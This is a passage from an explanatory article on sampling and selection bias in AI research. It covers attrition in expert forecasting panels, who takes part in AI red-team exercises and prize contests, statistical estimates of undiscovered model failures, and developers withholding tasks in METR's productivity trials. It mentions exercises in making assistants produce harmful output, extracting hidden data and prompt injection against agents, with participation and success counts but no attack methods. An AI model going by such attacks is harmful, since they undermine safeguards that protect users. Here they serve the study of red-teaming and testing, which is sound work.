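| Public | about 1,400 | 1,022 | about 73% |

The superforecasters were the most reliable respondents, although they earned less per hour than the experts. They spent a median of 90 minutes on each survey, compared with 44 for the experts. People who forecast as a hobby probably need little encouragement to take part. The differences between the four kinds of expert are small enough that chance could explain much of them. Some of the people who missed the second survey may also have answered the third.

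Murphy and colleagues report that the number of experts completing a survey fell by 23% between the first and second rounds and by 4% between the second and third. The 23% is hard to reconcile with the table, because a fall to 277 would be only 18% even if all 339 experts had answered the first survey. LEAP's preliminary results had 361 participants, and 277 is 23% below that, so the reported 23% may include people whom the organisers later removed from the sample.

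LEAP weights its experts' answers by raking, so that respondents match the first invitation list on experience, age, gender, continent, education, employment at a leading AI lab and ties to effective altruism, a movement that includes many people concerned about risks from AI. It also gives the four kinds of expert equal weight. People with ties to effective altruism were 28% of respondents but 14% of those invited. Staff of leading labs were 8% of respondents and 18% of those invited.

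In the first three surveys, weighting left the typical expert forecast unchanged, although the largest shift on a single question was a nontrivial 0.38 standard deviations. Recalculating the weights for each survey would also correct for departures linked to the characteristics used for weighting. It wouldn't help if, say, the more sceptical policy researchers left and the less sceptical ones stayed. The superforecasters' answers are unweighted.

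### LEAP's first repeated question

LEAP first repeated a question in its eighth survey, in April and May 2026. The question was where AI's impact by 2040 would rank on the statistician Nate Silver's scale for comparing technologies, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports how answers changed among the 264 experts and superforecasters who had also answered nine months earlier.

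| Group (people who answered both times) | Mean level in 2025 | Mean level in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

These increases can't come from people joining or leaving, so some members changed their answers. But 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% raised theirs by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by more than one.

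At most 399 of the experts and superforecasters in the published sample could have answered the first survey, so the comparison covers at least two-thirds of those who did. If a third of the experts were missing in 2026, they would have had to lower their forecasts by about 0.4 levels to cancel the rise among the rest. That is possible but would be surprising, because the missing experts would have moved twice as far as the others, in the opposite direction.

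Readers can't make this check for most LEAP results, because most questions are new. The Forecasting Research Institute's summaries of two other rounds, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), don't give the number of respondents. Changing membership matters less for comparisons within a round. In the ninth survey, for example, the median expert gave a 2% probability of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. Panel turnover can't explain that gap, because the same panel considered both scenarios in the same survey.

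### Weights for people who leave

Unlike the organisers of a one-off survey, panel organisers know what the members who left thought when they joined, so they can base inverse-propensity weights on each member's earlier answers as well as on age or employer. In the opening example, all the worried members stayed but only half the sceptics did, so giving each remaining sceptic a weight of 2 brings the mean back to 7%.

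This assumes that people who left have since changed their minds by the same amount, on average, as people who stayed and had the same earlier answers and characteristics. That is reasonable for someone who changed jobs and lost access to an old email account, but much less so for someone who left because a year of AI news had convinced them that the exercise was pointless.

Panels can at least partly avoid losing touch with their members. NIMLAS (2026), in a review of attrition in long-running studies, treats keeping track of participants between rounds as a separate kind of remedy, which collects contact details rather than survey answers. AI researchers often change employers, so a panel could ask for a personal email address at the start and check once or twice a year that it still works.

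### Adding new members

A panel that loses only 2% of its members each month will still lose about half of them in three years, the minimum length planned for LEAP. Organisers can replace lost members with a refreshment sample, a new group drawn from the target population. For example, NORC, a US survey organisation, has recruited about 5,000 households a year to refresh its AmeriSpeak panel. Of the more than 85,000 members recruited so far, over 70,000 are still available.

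A refreshment sample also helps to measure the bias that attrition causes. New and continuing panel members answer the same questions in the same month, so a difference between their answers may indicate that the continuing members have become unrepresentative. The organisers should draw at least some of the new members from the original list, because people who entered the field after it was compiled may hold different views for reasons unrelated to attrition.

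In 2001 the economists Keisuke Hirano, Guido Imbens and Geert Ridder and the statistician Donald Rubin showed how a refreshment sample can correct even for people who leave because their opinions have changed. Raking is one way to calculate the correction. Suppose 1,000 people answer the first round, half are worried, and 660 remain by the second round. A refreshment sample shows that 40% of the whole population is now worried.

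| First round → second round | Stayers | Stayers raked to both totals |
|---|---|---|
| Worried → worried | 288 | 320 |
| Worried → not worried | 90 | 180 |
| Not worried → worried | 72 | 80 |
| Not worried → not worried | 210 | 420 |

Among the stayers alone, the worried share falls from 57% to 55%, which understates the real fall from 50% to 40%. Attrition weights based on first-round answers give a second-round share of 51%, which suggests a slight rise. Raking adjusts the stayers' weights until half are worried in the first round and 40% in the second. With these weights, 18% of the original group stopped worrying and 8% started. The refreshment sample can't show this by itself because its members answered only once.

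The method assumes that a person's chance of staying is the product of two factors, one that depends on their first answer and one that depends on their current answer. In this example, people who are now worried had a 90% chance of staying and everyone else had a 50% chance, whatever they had thought before. The method would fail if changing their minds itself led people to leave, for instance because they felt embarrassed about contradicting a published forecast.

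It also needs an unbiased refreshment sample. If only 15% of the new experts answer, their 40% may be as wrong as any other survey's result, and raking will reproduce any error.

### Forecasters who come and go

Many panel members skip a round and then return. Central banks have dealt with this for decades in their surveys of professional forecasters. *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (Johnson, Luciani and colleagues, 2026) studies the European Central Bank's quarterly survey on inflation. More than 130 forecasters have taken part since the survey began, but more than half do not participate regularly.

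Suppose a bank surveys two forecasters and weights them equally. Ana usually predicts 3% inflation and Ben 2%, so the average is 2.5%. One quarter Ben doesn't answer and Ana repeats her 3%. If the bank averages only the answers it receives, its forecast rises to 3% without any news. It could instead reuse Ben's last answer, but then it would miss any change in his view. If bad news leads Ana to predict 4%, for example, Ben would probably have raised his forecast too.

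Johnson and colleagues' method keeps Ben in the calculation and infers his forecast from Ana's:

**Ben's expected forecast = his usual forecast + b × (Ana's forecast − her usual forecast)**

The coefficient b measures how closely Ben's forecasts follow Ana's. If b is 0.8, Ben's expected forecast is 2 + 0.8 × 1, or 2.8%, and the combined forecast is 3.4%. The method also widens the range of uncertainty, because Ben's forecast is now an estimate. As inflation figures come in, it re-estimates how much influence each forecaster should have.

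The team tested this on 99 quarters of forecasts from 16 of the most regular participants, using the first 42 quarters to set up the methods and the other 57 to compare them. The error column below shows the typical error of each method's central forecast divided by the simple average's error. The score column shows how much probability each method gave to the inflation that occurred, and higher is better.

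| Method | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Average whoever answered | 1.00 | 0 |
| Reuse each missing person's last forecast | 1.03 | −8.5 |
| Fill gaps with each person's own average | 1.05 | 2.2 |
| Give more weight to people with smaller past errors | 1.13 | −0.9 |
| Johnson and colleagues' method | 0.92–0.93 | 31.9–33.1 |

An 8% reduction in error is modest, but the improvement in the score is large. Most of the gain came during the COVID-19 pandemic and the surge in inflation that followed, and the method did worse than the simple average for a while in the middle of the period. The main findings also held with 20 forecasters and with forecasts of unemployment.

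The method assumes that a missing forecaster's views still relate to the others' in the usual way, so it can't detect when someone hasn't responded because they have changed their mind. In the study, people who took part more often made smaller errors, which suggests that absences aren't random.

A bigger obstacle for AI panels is that a forecast about 2040 can't be used to judge a forecaster's accuracy until 2040, whereas new inflation figures come out every few months. An AI panel could still use the simpler part of the method, which fills in a member's missing answer using that person's earlier forecasts and the changes in similar members' forecasts. It could then publish the result beside the average of those who answered.

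### When the questions change the people

Panel conditioning is a change in people's answers caused by taking part in earlier rounds of the same study. A member who is asked to forecast AI's impact in June may then read more about it and give a better-informed answer in September. Another may remember their earlier figure and repeat it to seem consistent, or learn which answers let them finish the survey fastest.

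LEAP deliberately encourages some of this. Members see background data with the questions and can compare their forecasts with other people's. The organisers also plan to show members how accurate they were as earlier questions resolve. This may well make them better forecasters, but after three years of monthly practice and feedback, they could be less typical of experts who have never joined a panel, even if no member has left.

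Conditioning is hard to separate from attrition because both make long-standing members differ from newcomers. Suppose long-standing members put a risk at 12% on average, and a refreshment sample puts it at 9%. Organisers can compare the long-standing members' first answers with those of everyone who joined at the same time. If the averages were 10% and 8%, the people who stayed started two points higher, which leaves one point of the gap for conditioning. This assumes that the newcomers resemble the original recruits and that the two-point difference would otherwise have stayed the same. Neither is certain. For example, people who enjoy thinking about AI risk may be more likely both to stay and to change their views as they learn.

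A randomised design better isolates the effect of having answered a question before. In the first round, the organisers ask a random half of the panel the question and ask the other half a different one of similar length. A year later they ask everyone the first question. Both halves have had the same number of surveys and about the same reasons to leave, so a clear difference between their answers would probably come from having answered that question before. The design can't measure the general effect of a year on the panel, because both halves share it, and it halves the number of people whose answers the organisers can compare over time.

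## Who takes part in red-team exercises and hands-on trials

A survey of AI researchers estimates an average, so leaving out a small group usually changes the result only a little. Leaving out a small group can matter much more in a red-team exercise, in which people deliberately look for failures in an AI system. Suppose only 2% of possible testers know enough chemistry, or enough Tamil, to notice a certain kind of failure. If none of them takes part, the exercise misses every failure of that kind, and the organisers can't tell from the results that anything is missing.

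### The chance of recruiting a rare skill

If 2% of entrants have a skill and people arrive in random order, the chance that at least one of the first n has it is

**chance = 1 − 0.98ⁿ**

If people with the skill enrol half as often as others, they make up about 1% of entrants instead of 2%.

| Share of entrants with the skill | Chance of at least one in the first 50 | Chance in the first 200 | Entrants needed for a 95% chance |
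|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 64% | 98% | about 150 |
| About 1% | 40% | 87% | about 300 |

The difference in enrolment matters most in small exercises. Real specialists may also be busier than hobbyists and sign up later, which would make the first 50 participants even less likely to include one. Early survey answers can likewise come from an unusual group.

Organisers who know they need a chemist can invite one, but open recruitment is more useful for finding skills they hadn't thought to look for.

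### Invited specialists

OpenAI picks outside testers to suit each model. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, explain that the company first decides which risks to examine and then looks for people with relevant expertise. It also considers testers' education, age, gender, location and languages. It prioritized areas such as natural science and cybersecurity for the language model GPT-4, and misinformation and bias for the image generator DALL-E 3.

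Company staff usually choose the first areas to test because they know the model before anyone else does. Outside testers can then suggest more, but if staff overlook an area completely, they may not invite anyone who would have thought of it. Ahmad and colleagues don't say how many people OpenAI invited or how many declined, so readers can't calculate a response rate.

The account describes two things that could affect who agrees to take part and who stays. Testers get early access to new models, which can help their own research or business. The work can also cause psychological harm, especially to people from marginalised groups, who may be the best placed to recognise some failures. Ahmad and colleagues recommend fair pay, mental health support and informed consent.

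Singapore's government recruited people for a red-team exercise because most red teaming had focused on Western concerns, according to the University of Tokyo's *Event Report* (2024). Singapore AISI's *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) reports that more than 350 people from nine countries tested four language models for biased stereotypes, in English and regional languages. If the countries were equally represented, each had about 39 people. A group of that size has only a 55% chance of including someone with a skill that 2% of entrants have, so even a large regional exercise can be small for any one language.

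### Paid crowd workers

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic paid 324 people in the United States to try to make AI assistants say harmful things (*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, 2022). All but 17 came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, where they earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for every five conversations.

About 50 of the red-team participants made roughly 80% of the 38,961 attempts, an average of around 620 each, compared with about 28 each for everyone else. These figures don't measure how many problems each person found. The most prolific people weren't necessarily the most useful, because payment per task rewards speed and some workers produced many near-identical attempts with little thought.

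Ganguli and colleagues checked whether prolific or unusually effective workers had distorted their main results, and found no significant effect. But those results compare how hard different models were to attack, and that comparison can be sound even if all 324 people overlooked the same failure.

The crowd missed some kinds of attack. Ganguli and colleagues saw none that involved writing code, even though the models were trained partly on code. Anthropic's staff also tested the models informally and found successful kinds of attack that the crowd's data didn't contain.

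Only 115 of the 324 workers (35%) completed a survey about their background, so it is hard to say whose skills were missing. About two-thirds of the respondents had a college degree, compared with a third of the US population. Because the survey was anonymous, the team couldn't examine whether people with different backgrounds found different things. The team also didn't know what expertise the workers had.

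### Public events and prize contests

At the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023, any attendee could queue to test AI models. The organisers' slides of initial data, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list 2,244 participants over two and a half days, including 220 students whom a nonprofit flew in from 18 states. Participants submitted 6,384 conversations for grading, and the graders accepted 2,702 (42%, although the slides give 45.39%).

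The three winners had 21, 19 and 18 accepted submissions, together about 2% of the total. Accepted submissions were therefore not concentrated in the top three, though the slides don't show how the rest were distributed. The format may have limited the winners' share, since there were just 21 challenges and little time.

Participants held 2,350 conversations about extracting a hidden credit card number but only 414 about harmful behaviour that appears in languages other than English. The headcount of 2,244 is therefore a poor measure of how thoroughly people tested any one subject.

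According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, participants in the 2024 event examined a single model and practised reporting its flaws, instead of looking for one-off prompts that worked on several models. Reporting a general flaw probably takes more skill and patience than getting a single surprising answer, so this format may attract fewer casual visitors.

Online contests with prizes keep people working much longer. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, of which more than 62,000 succeeded. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week contest with $40,000 in prizes and 464 participants.

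| Exercise | Participants | Attempts per person | Successes per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, 2022 | 324 | 120 | about 42 (by their own rating) |
| DEF CON, 2023 | 2,244 | 8 | 1.2 |
| Prize contest, 2025 | almost 2,000 | about 900 | about 31 |
| Prize contest, 2026 | 464 | 585 | 19 |

The exercises counted attempts and successes differently, so the table is only a rough guide to how hard people worked. The averages also hide large differences between individuals. Dziemian and colleagues say that a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on their results, so the contest might have found noticeably less if one of them had not taken part.

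A contest's total attendance can also be much higher than the number of people who tested each model. In the 2026 contest, most of the 13 models were each tested by 130 to 160 people, about a third of the 464 who took part. If people with a rare skill made up 1% of entrants, the chance that at least one of them tried a given model was only about 73–80%. The organisers hid the models' names and randomised which one each person saw first. Otherwise, a disproportionate number of people might have tested the most famous model.

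### Estimating what nobody has found

Ecologists have a similar problem when they count species, because a survey of a forest never records every beetle. In 1984 the statistician Anne Chao published a formula, now called Chao1, that estimates the number of unseen species from the rarest ones seen. For a red-team exercise it becomes

**estimated total = distinct problems found + (problems found once)² ÷ (2 × problems found twice)**

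If many problems have turned up only once, there are probably many others that haven't turned up at all. Suppose testers find 60 distinct problems, 30 of them once and 10 of them twice. The estimated total is 60 + 30² ÷ (2 × 10), or 105, which suggests that at least 45 problems remain to be found.

The formula is easiest to derive when all S problems are equally easy to find. If each gets λ (lambda) reports on average and reports arrive at random, the expected numbers of problems are

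- no reports: S × e^(−λ)
- one report: S × λ × e^(−λ)
- two reports: S × λ² × e^(−λ) ÷ 2

Squaring the second line and dividing by twice the third gives the first line, S × e^(−λ). When some problems are harder to find than others, the expected number of unseen problems is larger than the formula implies. *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality* (Chao and Colwell, 2017) therefore describes estimates of this type as lower bounds.

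The estimate of 105 is also imprecise. The interval method in Chiu (2023), *A more reliable species richness estimator based on the Gamma–Poisson model*, gives a 95% range of about 78 to 175. That range covers only chance variation and assumes that the method's other conditions hold.

### Unequal skill and shared methods

Chiu warns that estimates like Chao1 can be far too low when samples are small or some species are much harder to detect than others. Suppose a system has 100 easy problems, which get two reports each on average, and 100 hard ones, which get 0.1 each because few entrants have the skill to find them. Testers would find about 96 problems and miss 104, but the Chao1 estimate of the number missed would be only 24. If nobody present could find the hard problems, they would have no effect on the estimate.

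Shared methods lower the estimate further. In the earlier example, suppose someone posts a technique in the contest's chat group, and other people use it to report 15 of the 30 problems that had been found only once. Now 15 problems have been found once and 25 twice, so the estimated total falls from 105 to 64.5. The search then looks almost complete, even though nobody has found a new problem.

The formula can also overestimate the total. If organisers assign each specialist a separate subject, most problems will be reported only once because only one person looked there. Deleting duplicate reports before counting causes a larger overestimate, because all 60 problems then appear to have been found once. The version of Chao1 for cases where no problem was found exactly twice would add 60 × 59 ÷ 2 to the original 60, giving a total of 1,830.

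Organisers should therefore keep duplicate reports but count how many different people found each problem, so that someone who reports the same failure five times counts once. Chao and Colwell describe a version of the formula, Chao2, for this kind of data. It still assumes that the people are a random sample and work independently, which contest participants rarely do.

Someone also has to decide which reports describe the same problem. When Ganguli and colleagues had several people rate the same conversations, the raters often disagreed even about whether an attack had succeeded. If an organiser merges similar failures into broad categories, fewer problems will count as found only once, and the estimate will fall.

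### From testers to users

Dividing the number of problems found only once by the total number of reports gives the chance that the next report will describe a new problem. If the 60 problems came from 200 reports and 30 of those problems were found only once, the chance is 30 ÷ 200, or 15%.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, propose this figure as a cautious guide to whether software is ready for release, though it is cautious only on average. In their simulation of 20 equally common bugs and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29% and the true chance of encountering an undiscovered bug averaged 28%, but the estimate was too low in nearly half of the samples.

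They also point out that the 15% figure applies to users only if the reports come from users' own encounters. Red-teamers behave very differently from ordinary customers, so with red-team reports, 15% would be the chance that the next report describes a new failure, not the chance that a customer meets an unknown one.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a stricter method, which calculates an upper limit on the chance of a new kind of failure. Testers can check the limit after every session and stop when it is low enough. In a trial on about 5,000 recorded sessions with coding agents, the method needed around 3,000 sessions on average to establish that this chance was below 10%.

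Their method can also weight the test sessions to match what users do, provided the organisers know how testers' tasks differ from users' tasks. Li and colleagues add that the method does not account for how much harm a failure would cause. A very rare catastrophic failure could remain even after the limit has fallen below any practical threshold.

### When an early round finds little

Suppose an organiser thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a serious flaw that only people with a rare skill could find. These people make up 1% of entrants, and each has a 50% chance of finding the flaw if it exists. A round with 50 entrants would then have about a 22% chance of finding an existing flaw. If the round finds nothing, the organiser's estimate should fall only from 50% to 44%. If 200 entrants find nothing, it should fall to about 27%.

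An early round may be even less informative, because people need time to learn how a system behaves. In the 2026 contest, successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout, so participants showed no sign of running out of successful attacks. The trend doesn't show how many distinct problems remained, since many successes could have used the same weakness.

Chao1 doesn't help when a round produces very few finds. If three people report the same problem and nobody reports any other, the formula gives an estimate of one problem in total. The estimate would be the same whether the system was nearly flawless or the three people had learned the same trick.

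A single verified failure proves that a system can fail in that way, however unrepresentative the person who found it. Finding no failures is much weaker evidence, but organisers can make it more informative by publishing how many people with each relevant skill took part and how long they spent on each subject.

### Developers who didn't want to work without AI

Trials that measure how much AI helps people work are closer to surveys than red-team exercises are, because they estimate an average effect. They usually compare work done with AI to work done without it, so volunteers must accept that they may have to work without AI. The people who benefit most from AI have the strongest reason to refuse, and that reason grows as the tools improve.

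METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a trial from February to June 2025 in which experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. The trial had 16 participants, according to Davison's *Does AI really make coding faster?* METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of whom had been in the first. Participants proposed more than 800 tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one.

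| Group | Change in time taken when AI was allowed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, say these later figures are an unreliable guide to AI's effect. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of the participants, 30–50% said they withheld some tasks for the same reason. METR concludes that the trial probably underestimated how much AI speeds up these developers.

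Random assignment can't correct for tasks that developers withhold from a trial. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would cut the time by 10% on six of them and by 60% on the other four. The average saving is 30%. If the developer withholds three of those four, the average saving on the remaining seven tasks is only 17%. The trial would measure that 17% correctly, but the result would apply only to the tasks the developer was willing to do without AI.

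Tasks that people abandon after assignment cause a different error, because the tasks completed with AI and those completed without it may no longer be comparable. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If the abandoned tasks would have taken longest by hand, working without AI looks faster than it was.

METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour. As in surveys, payment can change who agrees to take part, and METR thinks the cut probably contributed to the problem. Based on interviews and surveys, it believes developers' higher expectations of AI mattered more. But because pay and expectations changed together, METR can't tell from the trial how much each contributed.

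In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the pseudonymous blogger TFD (2026) used the published data to explore how large the bias might be. The speedup was 6% overall, 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. TFD then supposed that half the developers and half the tasks were missing, and that the missing ones resembled those with the largest speedups in the data. This raised the estimate to about 20%.

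TFD presents this as a rough exploration, not a correction, and deliberately uses assumptions that favour a large speedup. METR thinks selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which would make 20% too high. However, one developer told METR about avoiding tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but two with AI, which would be a 90% saving, far more than TFD assumed for any missing task. Developers' own estimates need caution, though, since Davison reports that those in the first trial believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had slowed them down.

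METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay, and trials in which everyone gets fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. Developers would then have less reason to withhold particular tasks, but even more developers might refuse to join. A trial could also draw tasks at random from each developer's existing list of work and record every refusal, along with the developer's estimates of how long the task would take with and without AI. Those estimates would be imperfect, but they would show how much work the trial had missed and whether developers expected AI to help most with that work.
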